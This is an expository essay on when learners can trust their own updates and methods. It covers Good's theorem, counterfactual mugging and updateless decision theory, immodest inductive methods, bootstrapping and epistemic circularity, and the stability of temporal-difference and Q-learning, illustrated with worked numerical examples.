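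Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, and a 50 per cent chance that you will hear about it if it is raining. If it isn't raining, you will certainly hear nothing. If you conditionalise only on what you hear, your probability for rain rises to 1 after a report and stays at 0.5 otherwise, so your expected squared error is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. But silence is some evidence of dry weather. If you take it into account, your probability falls to 1/3 when there is no report, and your expected squared error is about 0.167.

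The first rule also fails the averaging condition. You would expect your later probability of rain to be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, although it is now 0.5. Schoenfield proves that, in general, you maximise expected accuracy by conditionalising on the fact that you learned what you did, not just on what you learned. The two rules agree when the evidence forms a partition and you are sure to learn the true part.

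Schwarz uses a similar point to explain how a crime novel can be spoiled. Someone who reads a plot summary learns who the villain is, and also learns that they now know this. Only the second fact makes the book less enjoyable.

As Schoenfield points out, a learner that follows her rule must be certain of what it has learned. Dorst and colleagues consider learners that are less sure of their own evidence or opinions. Suppose that, after some confusing experience, you will be 70 per cent confident in a hypothesis if it is true and 40 per cent confident if it is false, but you won't be able to tell exactly how confident you are. The reflection principle then fails. You will be 70 per cent confident only if the hypothesis is true, so if you now suppose that you will be 70 per cent confident, you should be certain of the hypothesis.

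Yet if you are at 50 per cent now, you should be happy to let this later self place your bets. When a bet on the hypothesis needs a chance of, say, 55 per cent to break even, your later self will take it if the hypothesis is true and decline it if the hypothesis is false. When the bet needs less than 40 per cent or more than 70, your later self will do what you would do now. Dorst and colleagues conclude that a change counts as genuine learning if you would let your later self decide for you, and that this condition does not require the reflection principle. The condition is still connected to Good's theorem but requires less self-knowledge.

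### When beliefs change the facts

All of these results assume that the learner's beliefs don't affect what is true. In 2013 Hilary Greaves described a case in which they do. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out in a minute. They can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 50 per cent chance of coming out, but if she is certain that there isn't, all ten will come out.

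If Emily believes what she sees, the best she can do about the other ten is to give each a probability of 0.5, for a total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she persuades herself that there is no child in front of her, that belief adds an error of 1, but she can be exactly right about the other ten, so her total is 1. Her expected accuracy is therefore higher if she believes something she can see is false.

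Most people take this as a reason to doubt the counting. One reply is that beliefs should fit the world, so we should assess Emily's beliefs with the world held fixed and ignore her influence over the summerhouse. That gives the right answer about the child in front of her. But it abandons the idea that a belief, like any other act, should be chosen for its consequences, and that idea made the accuracy argument resemble Good's.

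New information can make practical decisions worse in a related way when someone has predicted them. Schwarz imagines a psychologist who has worked out which of two boxes you would choose if you knew nothing about their contents, and has put a dollar in it. He offers you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90 per cent sure the note is right. If you don't read it, you will get the dollar. If you do, you will follow it and have only a 90 per cent chance of getting the dollar.

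Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Schwarz gives this case as a counterexample and thinks Skyrms's argument is probably fallacious. Both agree that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the player to leave a visible $1,000 behind. A player who follows evidential decision theory will refuse a free look into the closed box, because after looking they would take all the money whatever they saw, and being someone who does that is evidence that the closed box is empty.

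### Paying after a coin has landed

In these cases the agent can protect itself by not looking. It can't do so in **counterfactual mugging**, a problem posed by Vladimir Nesov in 2009. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes it as follows. Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether you would have paid on heads and, if so, gives you $100.

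Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. But suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for the money. You know that the $100 is no longer on offer, so paying simply loses $10. An agent that updates on the toss and then does what looks best will refuse, whether it follows causal or evidential decision theory. In advance, it would have preferred not to act on what it was going to learn.

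The agent conditionalises correctly, satisfies the reflection principle and is right that the coin landed heads. Good's theorem fails here because its proof lets the agent choose separately after each result, which assumes that the choice after heads affects only what happens after heads. Omega's prediction makes that choice affect what happens after tails too. Here the plan looks bad by the agent's updated probabilities, whereas the meteorologist had good reason to plan for a change that looked bad by her original ones.

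**Updateless decision theory**, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, recommends paying. An agent that follows it asks which response to its present observation it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. In symbols, on observing o, it takes the action a that maximises

E(utility | my response to o is a)

where E is an expectation under its original probabilities, which it never revises. In Dai's first version, the agent chooses each response separately, and this can leave it badly coordinated with itself. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks that it probably presses red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one. Dai's second version avoids this by choosing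 the whole policy at once, with a response for every possible observation.

Updateless decision theory still lets agents act on evidence. An updateless diner would compare whole policies in advance, and the best one is to call the grill and go to the noodle bar if the chef has left. That policy is worth 0.875, the same as for a diner who updates. The two approaches differ only when the response to one observation affects what happens after another.

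In a variation on the mugging, whether you should use what you have seen depends on exactly what Omega predicts. Omega's coin is now biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11, where the expected loss from paying $10 equals the expected gain from receiving $100. But if the chance of getting the $100 depends on how likely you are to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, an updateless agent will choose a single answer for all of them. Because the coin is fair on average, the agent pays even after a long run of heads.

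People disagree about whether a person ought to pay in the original problem. The argument for paying is that people disposed to pay do better on average, and would choose to have that disposition if they could. The argument against is that the person Omega asks for $10 is already in the world where the coin landed heads, and will gain nothing there. The disagreement is about whether to assess the single act or the policy it belongs to, and no further fact about the coin could settle it.

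For a learner, the more serious difficulty is that under updateless decision theory, an agent judges all its later choices by its earliest beliefs. That may be harmless if it considered those beliefs carefully. Demski and colleagues prove that under strong assumptions an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but they also point out that an agent with limited computing power can start with almost arbitrary beliefs, because it has not yet had time to think. They would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, but they have not yet found a satisfactory way to define what it "observes" when it learns something just by thinking longer.

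## Is a method's approval of itself evidence that it works?

The word "immodest" comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), he imagines someone looking for an accurate way to form beliefs from evidence. To pick the most accurate method, they would need to know the very facts they want to estimate. The best they can do is pick the method with the highest estimated accuracy, but they need a method to make that estimate. Lewis compares them to a shopper deciding which consumer magazine to trust when every magazine publishes its own ranking of consumer magazines.

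Lewis calls a method **immodest** if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He argues that nobody can fully trust a method without this property. Suppose the diner's way of judging restaurants implies that a newspaper critic's way is more accurate. If the diner fully trusts their own method, they should trust this result too and switch to the critic's. If the critic's method implies that a third is more accurate, they should switch again, and they can settle only on a method that is immodest.

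A bad method can easily recommend itself. Lewis borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and saw the answer "Yes".

How much immodesty helps depends on how many methods have it. Lewis tests a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. If m of the n things seen so far belong to a certain kind, and there are k possible kinds, the estimated chance that the next thing belongs to it is

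(m + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The number λ sets how cautious the learner is. The learner predicts as if it had already seen λ imaginary cases, spread evenly over the kinds. Suppose meals are either good or bad, and a diner has had one good meal at a restaurant. If λ is 2, the diner expects the next meal to be good with probability 2/3, and if λ is 0, the diner is certain it will be good.

Lewis measures accuracy by squared error and calculates that exactly one value of λ gives an immodest method. When all the evidence points the same way, or there isn't any, that value is 0. So after one good meal, the only immodest method in the family is the one that goes straight to certainty. Lewis thinks this method is plainly unreasonable, but he keeps the requirement of immodesty and suspects that the problem is the measure of accuracy.

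His result is also fragile. For someone with no evidence about a collection of 1,000 things, Lewis's formula implies that the method with λ = 2 recommends λ = 1.994, so it narrowly fails to recommend itself. A critic soon argued that the equations contain a mistake and that correcting it makes every admissible method in the family immodest. Each method would then rate itself best, as with a strictly proper scoring rule, and immodesty would not help in choosing λ.

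### Taking failure as a good sign

Induction means predicting that what has usually happened will keep happening. **Counter-induction** means predicting the opposite. Two diners predict every evening whether the grill will open, one by induction and the other by counter-induction. Over 20 evenings, the first always predicts that it will open, and the second always predicts that it will stay shut. It opens on 18 of them.

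Each diner estimates their own chance of being right tomorrow. The inductive diner has been right 18 times in 20, so they say 90 per cent. The counter-inductive diner has been wrong 18 times in 20 and expects the pattern to reverse, so they also say 90 per cent. Each gives the other a 10 per cent chance. They have the same log and are equally confident in themselves, so we can't use their confidence to decide which of them to believe.

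In his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines beings who reason like the second diner. Asked why they keep using assumptions that never seem to work, they reply that the assumptions have never worked before. The grill's log records which diner has done better so far, but anyone who concludes that this diner will go on doing better is already using induction.

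Sometimes you should even think an outcome less likely because it has happened often. In another of the essay's examples, you draw nine balls from an urn and get three red and six white. If the urn-maker picked the chance of red at random, with every value equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. But if the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. The same draws support opposite predictions, depending on what you believed about the urn beforehand.

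However, the counter-inductive diner approves of their method only while it is failing. If it had been right on 18 evenings out of 20, they would expect it to be wrong next time and would recommend the inductive diner's method instead.

### A magazine that ranks itself first

The philosopher Adam Elga develops Lewis's comparison in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). In his example, *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X, while *Smart Shopper* recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can take all of *Consumer Reports*' advice if it also tells readers to follow *Smart Shopper*.

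Elga applies the same reasoning to methods of forming beliefs. Suppose method M prescribes one belief for a person who sees lightning and then a rainbow, and method N prescribes an incompatible one. If M also prescribes switching to N after lightning, it prescribes both beliefs for the same experience. He concludes that a fundamental method, meaning one that no other method governs or evaluates, can be consistent only if it is dogmatic about its own correctness.

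Elga's argument leaves more room for change than it seems to. If the diner's rule already provides for learning faster after a change of chef, doing so doesn't count as switching to a rival method. The argument also applies only to fundamental methods, meaning those that aren't judged by any further method. If the diner also judges their way of rating restaurants by some broader kind of reasoning, their way of rating isn't fundamental, and the broader reasoning may give them reason to replace it.

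Elga uses the argument to solve a problem about disagreement. On a conciliatory view, you should move some way towards a respected friend's opinion when you disagree. But if the friend thinks that people should never do this, you would have to move towards rejecting the conciliatory view itself. Elga's solution is to conciliate about other subjects but not about how to respond to disagreement.

This looks like special pleading. Elga imagines a reader of *Consumer Reports* making a similar complaint, that the editors are strict with toasters and cars but have rated their own magazine first for twenty-eight years in a row. Elga says the editors should reply that they can't offer their recommendations as good ones while claiming that contrary recommendations are better.

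The reply clears the editors of bias, but it also means that their top ranking of their own magazine is no evidence of its quality, since the editors of a terrible magazine would have to rank theirs first for the same reason.

Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that Elga has not justified the exemption. The usual reason to conciliate is that a capable friend's disagreement is evidence that you have made a mistake. That reason seems just as good when the disagreement is about conciliation. Elga shows that a consistent view needs the exemption, but not why the evidence should stop counting there. The philosopher John Pittard defends the exemption by arguing that if you gave way to a friend who rejects conciliation, you would be relying on conciliation to do it, and so would defer to the friend's conclusion but not to their reasoning. Blessenohl replies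 that the usual argument from evidence does not support deferring to the friend's reasoning.

The danger is that a learner could protect any favourite estimate by treating the method behind it as fundamental. Elga's argument would then imply that the method should not recommend a rival method, even if the learner's own method was very bad.

### Checking a gauge by reading it

A learner might hope to do better by checking its method's track record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, applies this idea to eyesight. You believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I check by looking out of the window myself. If I take a photograph instead, somebody still has to look at it. An argument from a list of beliefs that passed such checks has **epistemic circularity**, which means that it supports the reliability of a source with premises drawn from that source. The conclusion,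 "eyesight is reliable", is not among the premises, but anyone who accepts them is already trusting eyesight in practice.

Jonathan Vogel illustrated the difficulty in 2000 with a driver called Roxanne, a case described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. Roxanne's fuel gauge works well, but she has no evidence that it does. When it reads "full", she trusts it and believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the reading and the tank agree. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this **bootstrapping**.

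Vogel used the example to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her habit of generalising from many cases are all reliable, so the theory seems to imply that she has learned that her gauge works. Vogel thinks she obviously hasn't, and he rejects the theory.

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. His later paper *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* describes someone who looks at a card that appears red, concludes that it is red, and counts this as a success for their colour vision. They go through a pile of cards this way without finding an error.

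A calculation shows what is wrong with Roxanne's record. The **likelihood ratio** of a piece of evidence is its probability if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the gauge has four marks. If it works, it points to the right mark 95 per cent of the time, and if it is broken, it points to a mark at random and is right 25 per cent of the time. Roxanne initially thinks the gauge is equally likely to be working or broken.

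| Result | Probability if the gauge works | Probability if it is broken | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roxanne records a match by reading the gauge twice over | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A dipstick agrees with the gauge | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| A dipstick disagrees with the gauge | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1/15 |

Her own test always gives a match, so even a thousand perfect scores leave her confidence in the gauge at 50 per cent. Three agreements with an accurate dipstick would raise it to about 98 per cent, and a disagreement on the first check would lower it to about 6 per cent. The dipstick is informative because it could have shown that the gauge was wrong.

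Roxanne goes wrong before she generalises, when she records each reading as certainly right. By her own figures, the chance that a given reading is right is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 60 per cent. If she recorded that chance for each of the ten readings, the log would add nothing to what she knew at the start. The philosopher David Barnett similarly argues that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about any subject, including its own reliability.

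Roxanne could also have predicted before she began that she would end up more confident, which violates the averaging condition for learning. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls this kind of inquiry "no-lose" because it might support a claim but could never undermine it, and argues that a theory of knowledge shouldn't permit such inquiries.

### Circles that can fail

If people could not use a source until they knew it was reliable, they would need a second source to check the first, and a third to check the second. People have only so many sources, so they would eventually either check them in a circle or stop trusting anything. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses that same source, and he thinks perception, memory and reasoning are probably all basic.

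He therefore defends some circular arguments. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that eyesight is reliable, then its good track record can justify them in believing that it is reliable. He admits that such an argument won't persuade anyone who really doubts their eyes, and that nobody can justify all of their premises at once. He later conceded, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a crystal-gazer could offer the same defence. If crystal-gazing is reliable, its record shows that it is. But people ask about reliability because they want to tell eyesight and crystal-gazing apart.

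Roxanne can't claim that she has no choice but to trust her gauge, since she could buy a dipstick. A learner's value estimates are usually more like her gauge than like eyesight, because the learner can check them against rewards, although many learners are trained partly on targets computed from their own estimates.

Even without a dipstick, Roxanne could have learned something from the gauge. Suppose she fills the tank and knows that her daily drive burns a quarter of it. Over the next three days, a working gauge will nearly always go from "full" to three-quarters, a half and a quarter. A gauge that points at random has one chance in 64 of showing those three readings in order. The readings can therefore be strong evidence that the gauge works, because they might have conflicted with what she knows about her driving. They would not expose a gauge that always reads slightly too high. The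 encyclopedia makes the same distinction about eyesight. If people's eyes failed at random, they would end up with many inconsistent beliefs, but if their eyes were wrong in a systematic way, they might never notice.

Some philosophers hold that this kind of fit is what justifies beliefs in general, so a belief that a source is reliable is justified by cohering with everything else a person believes. James Van Cleve objects that this lets Roxanne justify her belief in the gauge just as easily, since it coheres perfectly with her ten recorded matches. Agreement between sources is evidence only if they could have disagreed. A second gauge wired to the same sensor adds no evidence, and Elga points out that the same is true of a second adviser from a group whose members always think alike. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) also rejects a blanket ban on reasoning like Roxanne's, and argues that fairly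 modest restrictions are enough to block the bad cases.

Yudkowsky takes up the most extreme case, where the source in question is someone's whole mind. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he argues that people should keep questioning even their most basic principles rather than declare some assumption off limits, and should use their full intelligence to do it, since they have nothing else to use. He sees a reason to doubt his own brain, because natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. But selection would also have weeded out brains that learned nothing from experience. Similarly, he thinks people who lose their religion begin by noticing, while they still believe, that nobody is answering their prayers.

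He contrasts this with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Nobody could find out the weight of helium from such a sheet.

One objection from readers of the essay was that people can doubt only a few beliefs at a time while relying on all the others, so a mistake in the others can lock in a mistake in the belief under examination. Another reader wanted experiments in which programs using a particular version of a principle such as Occam's razor attempt real tasks and get a score. Yudkowsky himself asks whether most minds put together at random would end up wrong after becoming consistent with themselves. He answers that natural selection, not chance, produced human minds. But people discovered natural selection by using those minds, so this won't reassure anyone who distrusts them. He accepts that no argument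 could start from nothing, and he relies on common sense to tell a useful loop from the sheet of paper.

The fuel gauge example suggests a more definite test, which is whether the loop could have come out differently. The sheet's endorsement of itself would be the same whatever helium weighed. But people investigating the brain's origins might have found no evidence that brains track the truth, and they did find reasons to distrust brains on some subjects.

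Self-approval is therefore evidence that a method works only to the extent that bad methods don't approve of themselves. Suppose one method in ten is good, every good method recommends itself, and half of the bad ones recommend a rival instead. If a learner's method recommends itself, the learner should raise its confidence in the method from 10 per cent to about 18. If bad methods nearly always recommend themselves too, as crystal-gazing does, the learner's confidence should hardly change. Self-approval also gives the learner no reason to choose one self-recommending method over another.

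## Can value estimates be corrected by feedback that depends on them?

Many learning programs correct a value estimate by comparing it with a number computed partly from their other value estimates. They often end up with accurate estimates because each comparison also includes a reward from outside. Roxanne learned nothing from comparing her fuel gauge with itself because that comparison included no outside information.

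### Learning from the next estimate

The standard method of this kind is **temporal-difference learning**. Take the café that serves a dull lunch but keeps its weekend tables for regulars. To value the lunch, a diner could wait for the weekend and see how good the meal is. A temporal-difference learner doesn't wait. Straight after lunch, it moves its estimate of the lunch towards

reward from lunch + γ × current estimate of having a weekend table

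This sum is a **bootstrapped target**, a training target that the learner computes partly from its own current estimates. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much weight the learner gives to value one step ahead. Philosophers also use "bootstrapping" for what Roxanne did, but her procedure had nothing like the sum's first term, the reward.

Using an estimate can even work better than waiting for the outcome. Suppose the diner has had ten meals at the weekend tables, and seven were good. A friend booked nine of them, and the diner earned the other by eating the lunch, but that meal was bad. A diner who relies on outcomes alone will estimate that the lunch has no chance of leading to a good weekend meal, while a temporal-difference learner will estimate a 70 per cent chance. If the kitchen cooks the same way for everyone, the temporal-difference estimate is better because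 it draws on all ten meals.

The simplest case shows why the circularity does no harm. A learner gets a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, and γ is 0.9. The true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The learner starts with an estimate V of 0 and keeps replacing it with the target:

V ← 1 + 0.9V

The estimate goes from 0 to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and its distance from 10 shrinks from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56. Subtracting 10 from both sides shows why:

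new V − 10 = 1 + 0.9V − 10 = 0.9 × (V − 10)

Each step reduces the error to nine tenths of its previous size. After 22 steps, the estimate is within 1 of the truth. A learner that starts with an absurd estimate of 1,000 needs 66 steps to get as close.

By contrast, any number satisfies V ← V, which is in effect the rule Roxanne used, so a learner that starts at 1,000 stays there. The rule V ← 1 + V includes a reward but no discounting, so the estimate grows forever. With V ← 0.9V, where the reward is always 0, the estimate shrinks towards 0 from any starting point, which is correct. The reward therefore determines where the estimate ends up, and discounting reduces the effect of the starting point with each update. A task that always ends can do without discounting because the value of its last step doesn't depend on a later estimate.

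Real learners usually move only part of the way to the target. With a learning rate α of 0.2, the error in this example shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per step instead of 0.9. A learner can also collect several rewards before it uses an estimate. If it collects two, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81V, and each full update leaves only 81 per cent of the error.

The learner's present estimates affect the size of each correction but can't prevent it, so the argument that a learner must reject every change doesn't apply. The corrections do, however, depend on the reward, so if a fault doubles every reward, the estimate will settle just as smoothly at 20 instead of 10.

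### Corrections that move their own target

The error is sure to shrink in this way if the learner keeps a separate number for every situation. Most interesting problems have too many situations for that, so learners use **function approximation**, computing many estimates from a smaller set of shared parameters. Correcting one estimate then changes others, perhaps including the one in the target.

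To show what can go wrong, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. One situation leads to another, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The learner stores a single number w. Its estimate for the first situation is w and its estimate for the second is 2w. Setting w to 0 would make both exactly right. But if the learner updates only its estimate of the first situation, the rule is

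w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w) = w × [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, it reaches 2.16 after ten updates and about 2,200 after a hundred. On the first update, the estimate is 1 and the target is 1.8, so the learner raises w to 1.08. This also raises the target to 1.944, so the gap grows from 0.8 to 0.864. If γ were below 0.5, the target would move less than the estimate, and w would shrink towards 0.

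A learner that started with w at exactly 0 would stay there, because its estimate would match its target. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this correct answer a "repelling equilibrium" because the slightest error grows. An estimate may therefore agree with its own target even though the learner would never have reached it from any other starting value.

Updates in the second situation can supply the missing correction. In the original example, the second situation usually repeats before the task ends. If the task has a 10 per cent chance of ending at each of these steps, the situation lasts ten steps on average. With γ at 0.9, each update there lowers w by 0.76αw, while each update in the first situation raises it by 0.8αw. A learner that updates every situation as often as it occurs makes about ten updates in the second situation for each one in the first, and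 w quickly falls to 0. If it updates the two equally often, w still grows slowly. *TD Convergence* (2023) shows that some mixture of the two updates always brings w to 0, but the first situation must get a smaller share of them as γ rises or the second situation lasts longer.

Learning is **off-policy** if the learner evaluates one way of behaving with data from another. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain why TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, succeeded. TD-Gammon used function approximation and bootstrapping but learned from the same play that it was evaluating. An example by Leemon Baird had all three, and its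 estimates grew without limit. The survey says that any two are safe together, but *Learning to Play* (2026) warns that two may be enough for instability, so the survey's claim is better treated as a rule of thumb.

In practice, such learners are unstable more often than they fail completely. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained neural networks on 57 Atari games under 336 settings, with rewards and discounting that kept every true value at or below 100. Under plain Q-learning, 61 per cent of runs produced estimates above 100. Estimates often exceeded a million, but they usually came back down, and none grew without limit. If the learner in the two-situation example has a second number to adjust, its estimates also rise sharply and then return to 0.

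Computing targets from a separate copy of the network that the learner refreshed only occasionally also helped, because a correction couldn't immediately move its own target. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) makes a similar point about self-modification in general, that the part making the change must stay unmodified while the change is under way. But refreshing the copy eventually moves the target, and in the two-situation example using a separate copy only slows the growth of w.

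### Accurate estimates that mislead

A learner can also go wrong without bootstrapping. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives three small examples in which the learner waits for complete outcomes and estimates them perfectly for everything it actually does.

The examples can be restated as a diner's evening with two stops, a bakery and a bar, visited in either order. For each stop, the diner keeps a number that estimates the enjoyment still to come on arriving there. The diner fits both numbers to the route they have been taking, then chooses the route whose first stop has the higher number. The three versions of the example differ only in when the enjoyment arrives. In all of them, the evening is worth 0 if the bakery comes first and 2 if the bar comes first.

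| Version | Estimates from bakery-first evenings | Next choice | Estimates from bar-first evenings | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bakery 0, bar 1 | Bar first | Bakery 3, bar 2 | Bakery first |
| 2 | Bakery 0, bar −1 | Bakery first | Bakery −1, bar 2 | Bar first |
| 3 | Bakery 0, bar −1 | Bakery first | Bakery 3, bar 2 | Bakery first |

In the first version, the diner switches back and forth forever. In the second, they stick with whichever route they start with, because following either route produces estimates that favour it. A diner who starts at the bakery has visited bars only at the end of the evening, when there was nothing good left, so they never learn what a bar is like as a first stop. In the third, the diner always ends up on the worse route, even if they have been choosing between the routes at random and no matter how often they have started at the bar.

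Keeping separate numbers for first and second stops would fix all three versions. The diner's estimates are accurate for the route the diner takes, but the diner uses them to judge the other route, where a bar or a bakery has a different value. Accuracy on past experience is therefore weak evidence about a change that would take the learner somewhere new.

### Choosing and scoring with the same numbers

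Ordinary random errors can also feed back into the estimates. A diner estimates the value of ten restaurants, each with a true value of 0. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error.

This is **maximisation bias**, and Q-learning is prone to it because its target includes the highest estimate for the next situation. With γ at 0.9, the diner will overvalue going to the street by about 0.9 × 1.54, or 1.39, and may walk past a restaurant that is truly worth 1 to get there. The inflated estimate for going to the street then enters the targets for earlier choices. More meals on the street would reduce the errors, but a neural network can keep producing new ones. *Self-correcting Q-Learning*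 (2020) notes that economists have studied the same bias in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

**Double Q-learning**, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to score it. The learner trains two sets, A and B, on different experiences. It finds the action with the highest estimate in A and uses B's estimate of that action in the target. It also does this with A and B swapped, so that both sets improve. If A picks a restaurant because of a lucky error, B's error for that restaurant is as likely to be negative as positive. On the street of ten restaurants, the expected score is therefore 0, which is correct.

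Double Q-learning can underestimate the best choice when the options differ in value. Suppose one restaurant is worth 1 and another 0, with the same errors as before. The higher of two estimates averages 1.20, which is too high. With double Q-learning, A picks the better restaurant only 76 per cent of the time, so B's score for A's pick averages 0.76, which is too low. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that, with approximation errors, there can also be several sets of values on which the method may settle. Self-correcting Q-learning aims for an estimate between the two biases, but the setting that would remove the bias completely is generally unknown.

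A neural-network version usually takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the same network, so the two sets share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the resulting correction as partial, but it still helps. In the Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues tested a variant that separated choosing an action from scoring it but lacked the stabilising effect of a slow-moving target. It produced impossible estimates in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent for plain Q-learning.

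### When values depend on the policy

So far the true values have stayed fixed while the learner tried to find them, but sometimes they depend on how the learner tends to behave. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on different days. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving gets better results. If the car then always drives carefully and people find out, they may cut in front of it more often. The test was accurate for the days it was run, but it didn't measure the value of always driving carefully.

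Newcomb's problem is an extreme case. In Bell and colleagues' version, a visible box holds 5 and a closed box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the learner's policy, but not what the learner will do each time. If the learner takes only the closed box with probability p, that box holds 10 with the same probability. Taking only the closed box is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5.

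Whatever p is, the learner correctly estimates that taking both boxes is worth 5 more. It therefore takes both more and more often, p falls towards 0, and it ends up getting 5 each time. A learner that always left the visible box would get 10. Causal decision theorists would defend taking both, but a learner that aims for the highest average reward has failed to get it because it followed accurate estimates.

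A policy is **ratifiable** if every action it takes is among the best, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a value-based learner settles on must be ratifiable. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate once its policy settles and that it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. If outcomes change smoothly with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may not reach it.

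When feedback depends on a learner's value estimates, the learner may never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death knows your policy and will visit either Damascus or Aleppo. You get 10 if you are in the other city and 0 otherwise. If you always stay in Damascus, Death will be there and Aleppo will look better. If you always go to Aleppo, Damascus will look better. The only ratifiable policy, meaning one that gives you no reason to switch once you follow it, is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the best policy. But a common kind of learner takes the action with the highest estimate except in occasional random trials, so it never mixes the two evenly and cannot settle.

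Learners can do better when their probability of choosing an action rises gradually with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues changed the problem so that meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, which makes the best policy to go there two thirds of the time. A learner of this kind reliably found that policy, provided it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But neither kind of learner appeared to settle in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither can, though they haven't proved it.

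One possible remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions, much as an updateless agent chooses among policies. The learner could then learn that always leaving the visible box yields 10. Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this approach is practical.

### When biased updates earn more

Distorted feedback isn't always a disadvantage. Experiments suggest that people learn more from outcomes that support their choices. When they see the outcomes of both options, they adjust their value estimates more if the option they chose does better than expected or the one they rejected does worse. This looks like the simplest form of self-endorsement bias, and one might expect it to lower their reward.

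*A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) reports simulations of a learner that repeatedly chose between two options. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0 with some probability, and the learner saw both outcomes every time. It had one learning rate for outcomes that supported its choice and another for outcomes that went against it. The simulations compared the best biased learner with one that averaged past outcomes. When the learners always picked the option with the higher estimate, the averaging learner earned about 0.2 per cent more. At three increasing levels of randomness in choice, the biased learner earned 1.6, 4.6 and 5.5 per cent more.

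The bias made the estimates less accurate, but it helped a learner whose choices were noisy by exaggerating the difference between the options. In one simulation, the options paid out 65 and 35 per cent of the time, and a moderately biased learner came to value the better one at about 0.8. If its estimate of the worse option falls to 0.2, the gap between the estimates is 0.6, twice the true gap of 0.3. Under the researchers' choice rule, at the highest of the three noise levels, the wider gap raises the chance of picking the better option from 73 to 88 per cent.

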